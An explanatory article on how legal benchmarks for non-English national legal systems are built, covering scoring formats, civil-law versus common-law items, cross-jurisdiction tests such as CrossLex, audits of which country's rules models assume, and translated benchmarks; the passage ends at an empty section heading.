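# Legal benchmarks for non-English national legal systems: how they are built and how they differ from English-language tests

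## What is a legal benchmark, and what makes one national?

A legal benchmark is a fixed set of legal questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers put the questions to a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text, such as the models behind ChatGPT) and use the total score to judge how well the model handles law and how it compares with other models. A national legal benchmark covers the law of one jurisdiction, meaning a territory or legal order with its own binding law, such as Taiwan, California or Germany. The questions are usually in that jurisdiction's language.

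Legal benchmarks developed in English, and *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) still describes them as predominantly English. A question from a Taiwanese state examination shows what such tests miss. A widowed parent gave one son NT$1.5 million to study abroad and the other NT$1.5 million to open a shop, then died leaving NT$3 million in cash. The official answer is that the son who studied abroad inherits NT$2.25 million. Under Taiwan's Civil Code, heirs add certain lifetime gifts back into the estate before dividing it, including gifts for starting a business but not gifts for study. The estate therefore counts as NT$4.5 million and each son's share is NT$2.25 million, of which the son with the shop has already received NT$1.5 million. Ignoring both gifts, or adding both back, would give the son who studied abroad NT$1.5 million. All 13 models tested in *TW-LegalBench*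 (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) got the question wrong, with eleven answering NT$1.5 million and two answering NT$0.75 million.

### Items, scoring rules and kinds of task

A question like this one, together with its official answer, is called an item. Multiple-choice items are usually scored by accuracy, the share of items on which the model picks the official answer. With four options, random guessing scores about 25%.

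The choice of item and scoring rule can greatly change a result even when the exam stays the same. In the multiple-choice part of the Japanese bar exam, a question usually lists several statements, and candidates must pick the option that correctly marks every one as true or false. Cao, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *JBE-QA*, split these questions into 3,464 separate true/false items. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) keeps the original all-or-nothing format. A model that judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would score 80% on separate items but only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) on all-or-nothing questions with three statements.

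Cao and colleagues also told the models to output only a 1 or a 0, and counted anything else as "false". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to add its reasons, and it scored an F1 of 0.055. (F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the statements a model calls true are true, and how many of the true statements it finds.) When the researchers showed the same model four worked examples first, it followed the format and scored 0.751, so the lower score was almost entirely due to the format of its answers rather than its grasp of Japanese law.

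Multiple choice is popular because a computer can mark it. The US multistate bar exam has 200 multiple-choice questions in seven areas of law, and American candidates may also have to take long written exams. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) leaves out the written exams on the grounds that they need human graders, who would cost too much at that scale.

Essay tasks come closer to what lawyers write. *GreekBarBench* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) uses 310 questions from Greek bar-exam papers. The model receives the facts of a case, a question and whole chapters of the relevant codes, about 62,000 tokens on average (a token is a word or a piece of one). It must write an answer that cites the facts and the articles it relies on. An LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) gives separate marks from 1 to 10 for the use of facts, the cited articles and the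 analysis, and the final score is the average of these marks.

In judgment prediction, a model reads the facts of a decided case and predicts the outcome, the sentence or the applicable articles. Chen and colleagues collected 14,325 Taiwanese criminal judgments for this task. They used only 535 as test cases, five for each of 107 offences, so that common offences would not dominate the test.

In extraction tasks, the model pulls specified information out of a legal text. One such task in LawBench, a test of Chinese law by Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023), is to find the suspects, victims and evidence in sentences from theft judgments. *UA-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) has models extract the legal norms from Ukrainian court decisions and, in separate tasks, classify the type of case or judgment.

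In a retrieval task, the model or a search system must search a whole collection of documents for the articles or earlier cases that bear on a question. *SG-LegalCite* (2026) tests whether a system can find the precedents that support the reasoning in a Singapore judgment. Benchmarks often leave retrieval out for practical reasons. Fei and colleagues, for example, skipped it because the case documents were too long for most models of 2023.

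### Codes and precedents

Most national benchmarks come from civil-law countries, while the English-language tests mostly cover common law. Civil-law judges mainly apply codified statutes, whereas in common law earlier court decisions are a main source of binding rules. Two textbook-style problems show how this difference affects the answer.

The American example comes from *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023). A company sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida, and a federal court must decide where its "principal place of business" is. The phrase appears in a statute, but the statute's wording does not settle the question. A lawyer would turn to *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), in which the Supreme Court held that the phrase means the place from which a corporation's senior officers direct its activities, so the answer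 is California.

The Greek example comes from Chlapanis and colleagues. A patient goes to a dermatologist to have skin tags removed, and the dermatologist's assistant burns the patient's face by applying pure acetic acid from a mislabelled bottle. The question is who is liable. Article 914 of the Greek Civil Code requires anyone who unlawfully causes damage to compensate the victim, so the assistant is liable. Article 922 makes employers liable for damage their employees unlawfully cause during work, so the dermatologist is liable too. The model answer relies on these two articles and cites no earlier case.

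Fei and colleagues say they built a separate test for China because judges there must ground their decisions in statutory articles, which makes understanding and applying the codes the most important skill. In *TW-LegalBench*, Chen and colleagues similarly write that comparison with precedents is less relevant in civil-law reasoning, "at least in examinations".

Civil-law and common-law traditions differ in emphasis, since each also uses the other's main sources. For Korea, a civil-law country, *Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark* (Oh, Hwang and On) supplies 1,103 supporting precedents with its 283 multiple-choice questions. A sample item in *JBE-QA* requires judging a statement about the Japanese constitution in light of Supreme Court precedents. On the common-law side, LegalBench has tasks on the US tax code and on the Uniform Commercial Code, a statute on the sale of goods. The difference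 is still strong enough to affect test design. *KoBLEX* (2025), a Korean benchmark that grades answers against statutory provisions, warns that its design may not suit countries such as the United States or the United Kingdom.

### The English-language yardsticks

Researchers who build a national benchmark usually compare it with one or more of three English-language designs.

LegalBench is the one closest to current practice. Guha and colleagues, a group of legal scholars and computer scientists, assembled 162 tasks from 36 sources, with an average of 563 examples per task. They sorted the tasks by a scheme that American law schools teach, in which a lawyer spots the issue, recalls the rule, applies it to the facts and reaches a conclusion. To these four kinds of reasoning they added interpretation and rhetorical understanding. The tasks look like this:

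- Issue-spotting: does a post on a legal-advice forum raise a question of welfare law?
- Rule-recall: what are the four requirements for a class action in federal court?
- Rule-conclusion: does the Uniform Commercial Code govern the sale of a bicycle?
- Rule-application: the same problems as for rule-conclusion, except that the model must explain itself and human graders check the explanation for errors and for real inference from the facts.
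- Interpretation: does this contract clause give one party the right to audit the other's books?
- Rhetorical understanding: does this sentence from a court opinion define a term?

Of LegalBench's 162 tasks, 118 test interpretation, 17 issue-spotting, 10 rhetorical understanding and 5 rule-recall, and the other 12 serve for both application and conclusion. In the interpretation tasks, which make up nearly three quarters of the benchmark, the model is given the relevant text, very often a clause from an English-language contract. A model could therefore earn a high average largely by reading carefully, with modest knowledge of American law. Anyone using LegalBench to forecast performance on, say, Korean law should probably look at the scores for each kind of reasoning before the average.

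Guha and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are only in English, lean towards American law and contracts, and exclude questions on which reasonable lawyers would disagree. They also point out that "American law" is a simplification, since California and New York may have different rules.

*LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021) is older and serves a different purpose. It bundles seven existing English datasets, six for classification and one for multiple choice, for models that learn a task from thousands of labelled examples. Four of the seven tasks concern European law: two cover violations of the European Convention on Human Rights, one covers the subject matter of European Union legislation, and one covers contract terms that may be unfair under EU consumer law. The other three use US Supreme Court opinions, contracts from US securities filings, and the holdings of US cases.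 It is therefore a mistake to treat LexGLUE as a common-law test because it is in English, as people sometimes do.

The third benchmark is a small part of a general test. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. One subject is professional law, which covers torts, criminal law, contracts, property and evidence. In the sample question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a "no salesmen" sign, drives up a hermit's driveway and sets off a buried explosive, and the model must say whether he can recover damages. The law questions are bar-exam material, and *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) reports that MMLU's extra training set for law contains past multistate bar questions. Models are scored on accuracy. When the test came out, the largest version of OpenAI's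 GPT-3 averaged 43.9% over all subjects and did little better than chance on law.

### Language and jurisdiction

LexGLUE's European half shows that the language of a test doesn't always match the legal system it covers. This mismatch can take several forms, and a score means something different in each.

Singapore has a common-law system and uses English as its legal language, but it has its own law. According to *SG-LegalCite*, only domestic precedents bind its courts, and foreign ones are only persuasive. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) presents SG-LegalClarify, the largest test of how models handle Singapore law. Scale AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released it in November 2026. Lawyers wrote 1,100 questions and deliberately left a decisive fact out of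 760 of them. Each of those 760 also has a version that includes the missing fact, which brings the total to 1,860 scenarios. A model can ask a simulated user for what is missing. Experts wrote 12,546 grading criteria, and a panel of three LLM judges checks the model's answers against them.

Across 19 models, the average answer met 53.8% of the mandatory criteria without web search and 63.0% with it. The best model reached 69.8% and 77.8%. Sehwag's explanation is that a model with general common-law knowledge can still go wrong where Singapore differs. The scores alone cannot establish this, since every question concerns Singapore law and the format is itself demanding. Without web search, models asked no clarifying questions in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts. But the format does not explain all the errors. With web search, the models, though fluent in English, met only 56.5%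 of the criteria for recalling the correct rule. Even when they had asked about every missing fact, they reached the right conclusion in just 55.6% of trials.

Switzerland is the reverse case, with one federal legal system and several languages. *Computational Law* (Küçük and Can, 2025), a review of legal datasets, describes a collection of 85,000 Swiss Federal Supreme Court cases from 2000 to 2020 in German, French and Italian. A model reads each case and predicts whether the court approved or dismissed the appeal. Because the same court decides cases in all three languages, gaps in a model's scores between languages reflect its command of German, French or Italian more than differences in the law, though the mix of cases may also differ by language.

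Germany and Austria share a language but have separate civil codes. Suppose a seller hands over a bicycle and the contract of sale later turns out to be void. In Germany the buyer normally still becomes the owner but has to give the bicycle back, because the transfer of ownership is legally separate from the contract. In Austria ownership does not pass without a valid contract, so the bicycle has belonged to the seller throughout. A German-language benchmark question about who owns the bicycle therefore needs to name the country, because the correct answer depends on it.

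European Union law is a single body of law with official versions in 24 languages. *LEXTREME* (Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues), the multilingual counterpart of LexGLUE, combines 11 datasets for classifying text and for finding names and other entities in it. Two of them, both of EU documents, cover all 24 official languages. Without those two, LEXTREME would lose 14 languages, including Spanish, Swedish and Czech. Good Spanish results on LEXTREME are therefore results on EU documents, and are weak evidence of how well a model handles the Spanish Civil Code.

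Niklaus and colleagues also publish a combined score that averages over languages. Its German part draws on court decisions from Germany, appeals to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and EU texts, so it is informative about legal German but does not measure competence in the law of any one country.

### Ten national benchmarks

A benchmark is national if one country's law determines its official answers. This excludes LEXTREME as a whole, as well as *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on international human rights law. SG-LegalClarify qualifies even though it is in English. Two Korean benchmarks also qualify, the *Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark* (KCL) and KBL, which *Developing a Pragmatic Benchmark for Assessing Korean Legal Language Understanding* (2024) introduced. *LEXam* (2025), which uses law exams from the University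 of Zurich, is a borderline case.

| Benchmark | Country, year | Origin of the items | Size | Task types | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench | China, 2023 | Statute database, earlier Chinese datasets and competitions, a legal-advice website | 20 tasks | Classification, extraction, sentence prediction, free text | Fei and colleagues |
| KBL | Korea, 2024 | Bar exam, plus knowledge and reasoning tasks | 2,510 bar-exam, 510 knowledge and 288 reasoning examples | Exam questions, knowledge, reasoning | *Developing a Pragmatic Benchmark for Assessing Korean Legal Language Understanding* |
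| KCL | Korea, 2025 | Questions with matching precedents | 283 and 169 questions | Multiple choice, essay | Oh and colleagues |
| JBE-QA | Japan, 2025 | Bar exams, 2015–2024 | 3,464 items | True/false | Cao and colleagues |
| GreekBarBench | Greece, 2025 | 65 bar-exam papers | 310 questions | Essay with citations | Chlapanis and colleagues |
| LEXam | Switzerland, 2025 | 340 university law exams | 3,628 questions, 2,867 of them open | Essay, multiple choice, true/false | *LEXam* |
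| TW-LegalBench | Taiwan, 2026 | State examinations, criminal judgments | 16,493 multiple-choice and 117 essay questions, 14,325 judgments | Multiple choice, essay, judgment prediction | Chen and colleagues |
| UA-JudgeExam | Ukraine, 2026 | Official question bank for candidate judges | 11,990 items | Multiple choice | Ovcharov |
| UA-Legal-Bench | Ukraine, 2026 | State register of court decisions | 8,465 examples in five tasks | Classification, outcome prediction, extraction | Ovcharov |
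| SG-LegalClarify | Singapore, 2026 | New questions by lawyers | 1,860 scenarios | Written answers, with clarifying questions | Sehwag |

The sizes in the table are not directly comparable, because an essay question that takes a candidate an hour and a single true/false statement both count as one item. Most of the benchmarks use material that a state or university had already produced for its own purposes, mainly exams and court decisions. Only the Singapore benchmark consists entirely of questions that lawyers wrote for it.

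A benchmark may cover more than the law of the country listed beside it. The Zurich courses behind *LEXam* include international, comparative and interdisciplinary subjects. Chen and colleagues found that 92.3% of the multiple-choice questions in Taiwan's state examinations concerned domestic law and 0.8% concerned international law. The rest did not depend on a particular statute, for instance because they tested basic legal concepts.

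## Do models notice that the law differs between countries?

The first argument for national benchmarks is that the same facts can require different answers in different countries. A model may apply one country's rule everywhere, and a test of only that country's law would not reveal the mistake. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, August 2026) tests models on identical facts under the law of China, California and Germany. Its opening example is a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership.

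### One purchase under three laws

According to Yang and colleagues, the contract may need the guardian's approval afterwards in China, the minor may cancel it in California, and in Germany it may need the parents' consent beforehand or approval afterwards. The statutes support this summary but contain exceptions that change the answer for some 16-year-olds.

China Justice Observer's *What Does the PRC Civil Code Say* says that minors in China aged eight or over need their legal representative's consent or later approval. Article 19 of the Civil Code makes an exception for acts that suit the minor's age and intelligence, so buying a cheap membership might be valid without that approval. Article 18, in China Daily's English text, gives full capacity to minors of 16 or over who live mainly on their own earnings. A 16-year-old who lives on factory wages could therefore buy the membership as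 an adult would.

The German rule is close to the Chinese one. The contract takes effect only if the parents approve it, and if the seller asks for their approval and they don't reply within two weeks, their silence counts as a refusal (section 108 in the University of Texas School of Law's *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*). But under section 110, the pocket-money rule, the contract is valid from the start if the minor pays with their own money (LawEuro's *Title 1. Capacity to contract*). European Consumer Centre Germany's *Contracts with minors* offers parents a sample letter arguing that this exception does not cover an internet subscription that costs much more than the child's pocket money.

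In California, a minor can cancel a contract before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards under section 6710 of FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code*, which does not mention parents. Section 6701 bars minors altogether from making contracts about personal property outside their immediate possession or control, and a lawyer might try to argue that this covers an online membership.

Suppose the parents approve the purchase and the teenager regrets it a month later. Under the rules on minors, the contract binds the teenager in China and Germany, but in California the teenager can still cancel. If instead the teenager lives on wages and the parents never hear of the purchase, the outcome differs in all three places. The contract is binding in China and valid until cancelled in California. In Germany, wages alone do not give a 16-year-old full capacity, so the contract normally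 still needs the parents' approval unless the pocket-money rule applies.

### How CrossLex works

Yang and colleagues built the benchmark in six stages:

1. They chose 55 legal issues that arise in all three jurisdictions, in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. For each issue they recorded the three rules, the expected outcomes and the supporting authorities. They also listed the facts that could vary, templates for wrong options, and words that would give away the country.
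2. They varied the facts to get seven versions of each issue, or 385 "fact groups". Most keep the issue's usual outcomes, and some deliberately make the three jurisdictions diverge.
3. A language model, Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-Plus, turned each fact group into questions with right and wrong options.
4. Three other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answered every draft question without seeing the provisional answer. A draft passed only if all three agreed on the answer and cited authorities that matched the recorded ones.
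5. Two legally trained reviewers independently checked each draft that had passed, and could accept, revise or reject it.
6. The team removed duplicates and divided the remaining 6,149 items into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. All items from one fact group stay in the same part.

The items come in three formats. A single-country question names one jurisdiction and offers several conclusions. In a joint question, each option is a complete set of conclusions for China, California and Germany, and the model picks one. In a matching question, the model must match each jurisdiction to the right conclusion from a pool. The main score for matching counts an item only if all three matches are right.

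Models must also cite the law they rely on. Yang and colleagues combine the answer and its citations in a score called Grounded Joint (GJ):

GJ = (1/N) × Σ 1[ŷₙ = yₙ] × F1ₙ

Here N is the number of items, ŷₙ is the model's answer to item n and yₙ is the official answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. F1ₙ is the F1 score of the model's citations measured against the official list. For example, the official list for a German question might contain sections 107 and 108. If a model gives the right answer but cites only section 108, everything it cited is on the list, but it found only half of the list. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, and the item adds that amount to the sum. A wrong answer adds nothing, however good its citations are.

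Yang and colleagues tested 17 models. The table gives the accuracy of the seven largest models and one small model, with the average GJ score over the three formats (all in %).

| Model | Single-country | Joint | Matching | Average GJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 47.8 |
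| GLM-5.2 | 97.8 | 99.1 | 62.7 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8 | 86.6 | 30.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 89.2 | 12.1 | 23.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models know the law of each place but often fail to match a conclusion to the right legal system. They call this the "binding gap". The way they selected and formatted the questions makes both claims less certain than they appear from the numbers.

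### Are the high scores too high?

The check in stage four removed questions that strong models get wrong. If GPT-5.5 had missed 100 of 1,000 sound draft questions, all 100 would have failed the check, and GPT-5.5 would have scored 100% on the rest. Its successor GPT-5.6 would probably have scored close to that. The reviewers could not restore these questions because they saw only drafts that had passed. The Taiwanese inheritance problem that all 13 models got wrong in *TW-LegalBench* would have had little chance of passing.

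Yang and colleagues do not say how many drafts failed the check, so nobody can calculate the size of the effect. It is not limited to models related to the three checkers, since Claude Opus 4.8 played no part in the check and also scored above 98% on both the single-country and the joint questions. Most likely, the remaining questions are easy for any strong model. If so, GPT-5.6's score of 99.6% shows that it knows the rules in this set, but is a poor guide to how often it would be wrong on an ordinary question of German or Chinese law.

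The single-country questions are more informative about small models. Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, got 94.8% right for China, 89.6% for California and 57.1% for Germany, so a test of Chinese law alone would have made it look reliable.

A separate problem is that high scores on the joint questions are weak evidence that a model can compare legal systems. These questions ask for three conclusions at once and should be harder than single-country questions, yet 15 of the 17 models scored higher on them. Qwen3-8B was right about Germany 57.1% of the time, so it could not have got all three countries right more often than that by answering country by country. Its joint score was 89.2%, so the answer options must have helped. A model that is sure of the Chinese rule can discard every option that has China wrong, and that may leave only one.

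### Does the matching format lower the score?

GPT-5.6's fall to 43.7% is the most striking result, and it is odd because the three models that checked the questions had to agree on the matching items too. GPT-5.5 was one of them, so it agreed with the other two on items that its successor got wrong more than half the time. Much of the difference probably comes from something other than legal knowledge.

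GPT-5.6's errors also cluster. It assigned the right conclusion to China in 47.6% of matching items, to California in 46.6% and to Germany in 50.7%. If these errors were independent, it would get all three right in about 11% of items (0.476 × 0.466 × 0.507). It got all three right in 43.7%, so it mostly got either everything right or everything wrong. A model that mixed up two of the jurisdictions would usually still get the third right.

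The models' citations are the best clue. On matching items, GPT-5.6's citations scored about 37% when its answer was right and only about 5% when it was wrong. These estimates come from its average citation score, 18.7%, and its GJ score, 16.0%, which counts only the citations attached to right answers. The difference of 2.7 points must come from the 56.3% of items it got wrong, which gives about 5% on those items (2.7 / 56.3). Gemini 3.1 Pro's citation score drops similarly, from about 53% on right answers to 5% on wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.8's drops only from 52% to 48%, so it cited about as much of the relevant law as usual when it chose the wrong conclusion.

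A model that confused German with Chinese law would presumably still cite some of the right articles. Near-zero citation scores look more like the result of answers that were empty, cut off or in a format the scoring program could not read. This is an inference from published averages, and only the raw outputs could confirm it. Until someone checks them, the 43.7% should not count as evidence that GPT-5.6 confuses the three legal systems.

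The results for Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 are better evidence that models sometimes confuse the laws of different countries. Their citations are sound even when their answers are wrong, yet they missed 13%, 28% and 37% of the matching items. Some of these errors may not be mix-ups between countries, because the pool of conclusions also contains distractors, some of which reverse a rule. My best guess is that strong models of mid-2026 sometimes attach a rule to the wrong country, but much less often than GPT-5.6's score implies.

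The low GJ scores are also hard to interpret because they don't distinguish wrong citations from sound authorities missing from the official list. GPT-5.6, for example, answered 99.6% of the single-country questions correctly but had a GJ score of 59.8% on them.

### Open answers about a named place

CrossLex gives models a set of conclusions to choose from, but people who ask a chatbot for legal help don't. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested models without such options in *Place Matters*. They took 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit, on housing, work, family, crime and traffic, and removed any sign of where the writer lived. They told three models from late 2024 that the events took place in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. Each model had to answer, cite a provision and summarise it, and lawyers compared the summary with the provision's actual text.

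The summaries were at least partly wrong in 45% of cases for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. All three cities are in English-speaking, common-law jurisdictions, so neither language nor legal tradition explains the difference. Curran and colleagues suspect that the models had seen less text about smaller jurisdictions. In Australia, answers that cited the federal Fair Work Act were wrong 39% of the time, while those that cited the tenancy act of New South Wales, a state with about 8 million people, were wrong every time. Newer models probably make fewer errors, so the gap between places matters more here than the error rates. The experiment also shows that naming the place is not enough if the model has learned little about its law.

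### When the user names no country

Users often do not name a place. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, June 2026) audits what models do in that case. Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts on public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming any country. They gave each prompt in English and in Chinese to seven models, four from US developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

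Each prompt was run under three conditions: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. This produced 2,520 responses. A bilingual annotator who did not know which model had written a response recorded the country whose rules it described. Responses that compared several countries or stayed general got separate labels. A second person relabelled 150 responses and agreed with the annotator on 83.3% of them.

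The table shows the share of responses that described only US rules or only Chinese rules (in %).

| Language and developers | US rules, no instruction | Chinese rules, no instruction | US rules, one answer required | Chinese rules, one answer required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, US models | 29.2 | 0.4 | 69.6 | 0.8 |
| English, Chinese models | 16.1 | 7.8 | 81.1 | 0.6 |
| Chinese, US models | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 58.8 |
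| Chinese, Chinese models | 1.1 | 61.7 | 5.6 | 46.1 |

The language of the question mattered far more than the developer's country. When instructed to give one answer, Chinese models described US rules in 81.1% of their English responses. Across all seven models, the same instruction led to US rules in 74.5% of responses to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts. Every model leaned the same way under every condition. Without that instruction, models hedged more in English, often comparing several countries or giving a general explanation.

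Part of the effect may come from the wording of the Chinese prompts. Wang and Suresh removed country names and local terms, but the prompts are in the simplified characters used in mainland China, and some still use the mainland's official vocabulary. The prompt on corporate income tax, for example, uses the mainland's name for the tax, which differs from Taiwan's. For those prompts, Chinese rules are a sensible guess. Wang and Suresh acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the translated wording or of hidden instructions that the companies add. Whatever the cause, a Chinese student in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese can get China's rules instead of Germany's.

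The prompts are also bare phrases, which real users rarely type. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used real English queries on many subjects, most of them not legal. When a query gave no sign of a country, an LLM judge found that responses defaulted to American laws, institutions or norms in 9.1% of cases without web search and 13.1% with it. These lower rates are unsurprising, since a question about foods high in protein, for example, has the same answer almost everywhere. One of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did improve with web search.

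For languages other than English and Chinese, the best evidence comes from *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), which tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age. In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, but overlap between the countries' true answers would account for only 26%.

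The apparent contradiction with Wang and Suresh, who found almost no US rules in responses to Chinese prompts, arises because the two teams counted different things. Mor-Lan and colleagues counted any response that included the American answer, even beside the correct local one. Those unnecessary additions made up 17.5% of responses, while the American answer replaced the local one entirely in only 6.5%. In one case of replacement, a response to a question in French about when "the constitution" was signed gave the date of the US Constitution.

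Models also favoured some countries over others that share the same language. When asked questions in Spanish, they brought up Spain, Mexico and Argentina too often, and Honduras and Bolivia too rarely. A Bolivian who asks about labour law in Spanish therefore has more reason to name the country than a Mexican does. Naming it does not remove the bias completely. When the prompt specified the country, the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes were American answers.

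A national exam usually cannot detect these defaults, because its questions name the country or leave it implied. To measure them, a benchmark would have to omit the country on purpose and credit models that ask which country's law applies, much as SG-LegalClarify does with other missing facts.

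## Can an English-language legal test be translated instead?

Translating LegalBench is easier than building a national benchmark, because it takes little more than a translation program, rather than exam papers, answer keys and lawyers who know the local law. Whether the translated test can replace a national benchmark depends on what the translator changes, because "translation" can mean three different operations.

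| Operation | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a foreign question into the local language | The wording | The foreign law that decides the answer | American questions put into Arabic |
| Translating a local question into English | The wording, including the legal terms | The local law | Taiwanese exam questions put into English |
| Changing only the instructions | The language that tells the model what to do | The question and the law | An Arabic question with English instructions |

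### One question that survives and one that does not

One LegalBench task consists of yes/no questions about online terms of service. Hijazi, AlHarbi and colleagues (2024) translated it into Arabic for *ArabLegalEval*, a benchmark of Saudi law. In one item, the model reads an extract from Google's terms and must say whether Google will help a user who thinks someone has used their content without permission. The answer is yes because, according to the extract, users can send Google a notice of infringement and Google will take appropriate action.

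To answer the Arabic version, a model has to understand the question, find the sentence about notices and see that it settles the matter. No step requires knowledge of American or Saudi law, so the item tests careful reading in both languages. The Arabic extract mistranslates one phrase, saying that users can post "a product" or a restaurant review where the English means a review of a product or a restaurant, but the answer is still yes. The translated item would fail only if it asked whether Google's clause is enforceable, because the answer depends on the country.

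LegalBench's hearsay task is different. The model must decide whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay, which American courts normally exclude. Suppose a witness testifies that her neighbour told her the defendant ran a red light, and a translator puts this item into German. The model then has to do the following:

1. Recall the American definition: a statement made out of court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true.
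2. Check where the neighbour spoke. It was outside court.
3. Check why a party offers the statement. It is meant to prove that the defendant ran the light, so the testimony is hearsay.

Even a flawless German translation of an American hearsay question tests American evidence law. German courts may hear a witness who reports what someone else said, and the judges decide how much weight to give the report. If the question asked whether the court may hear the witness, a model that gave the correct answer under German law would be marked wrong.

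Adding "under US federal law" would fix the item as a test of American law in German, which might interest a German firm with American lawsuits. Without those words, the question is ambiguous, and its language can lead a model to apply the wrong country's law. As the previous section showed, models that receive a question in Chinese tend to describe Chinese rules.

Most of the tasks that Guha and colleagues collected are closer to the Google item than to the hearsay item, because they supply the text to be interpreted. Many of them could be translated, though some depend on the vocabulary of American merger agreements. The tasks that can be translated safely are mostly those that need the least legal knowledge.

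### LegalBench in Arabic

Hijazi and colleagues translated only four LegalBench tasks, all on contracts and privacy policies, because these had "fewer localization requirements". The tasks contain 15,804 items, of which 10,931 concern whether a privacy-policy clause is relevant to a user's question.

The rest of the benchmark comes from Saudi sources. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote 10,583 multiple-choice questions from Saudi regulations, and lawyers checked 79 open questions taken from public FAQ pages. Translating American questions would not have produced, for example, the multiple-choice question about who attends a juvenile's trial if neither the juvenile nor a guardian can be there. The answer is a representative of the juvenile home.

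The team checked the translations in several ways, first comparing four translation systems on 14,000 examples from United Nations documents. They scored each system by how many words its output shared with the UN's own Arabic text. Opus MT, a free translation model, scored highest at 0.52, followed by Microsoft's Azure (0.45), Google (0.41) and GPT-4 Turbo (0.33). Opus MT's developers train it on a public collection that includes UN documents, so the comparison probably favoured it.

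GPT-4 then rated a sample of translated contracts from 1 to 5 and gave every one a 4 or a 5. Legal experts gave lower scores on five contracts with their questions, averaging 4.0 for Opus MT, 3.6 for Azure and 3.3 for Google. An outside legal expert also reviewed the translated data. Five examples allow only a rough comparison of the translation systems, and GPT-4's ratings add little because they hardly vary.

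Planting errors is a better way to check a reviewer. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 199 Bangladesh bar exam questions from Bangla into English without a lawyer's review. They then swapped answer options in 16 of the translations and asked two language models to find the mistakes. The weaker model caught only 3 of the 16, and the stronger one also flagged 29 unaltered translations. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis without the 25 suspect questions that contained no planted error, and no estimate changed by more than 2.1 points. This shows that bad translations do not explain their results, but not that the translations are legally correct.

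The scores on the Arabic contract questions depended heavily on the prompt. The table shows F1 scores on the terms-of-service task (in %).

| Model | Short instruction | Detailed instruction | One worked example | Several worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 31 | 57 | 90 | 62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90 | 89 | 86 | 89 |
| Command R+ | 59 | 43 | 89 | 35 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75 | 45 | 65 | 35 |

GPT-4 scored 31% with one prompt and 90% with another on the same Arabic questions, so a test using a single prompt could have ranked it worst or best of the four models. On the privacy-policy tasks, the highest scores by any model were 74% and 66%.

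On the Saudi multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o got 76.8% right without worked examples, while Command R, Command R+ and both sizes of Llama 3 scored between 68.1% and 68.2%. It is odd that the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 scored so similarly. On a translated task about contract clauses, with one worked example, the smaller version scored 56% and the larger 96%. The two halves of the benchmark therefore rank the models differently, but they also differ in question type, prompt and scoring rule, so Hijazi and colleagues' results cannot show whether the translated half predicts knowledge of Saudi law.

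The team also found that English instructions worked better than Arabic ones, and used them in all the translated tasks. Command R+ reasoned worse in Arabic. English instructions are reasonable if the aim is to find the best a model can do, but a Saudi user would normally type in Arabic and may get worse answers than the published scores suggest. The team told the models to answer in Arabic because GPT-4, as judge, gave correct answers lower marks if they were not in the language of the reference answer.

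### Taiwan's exam in English

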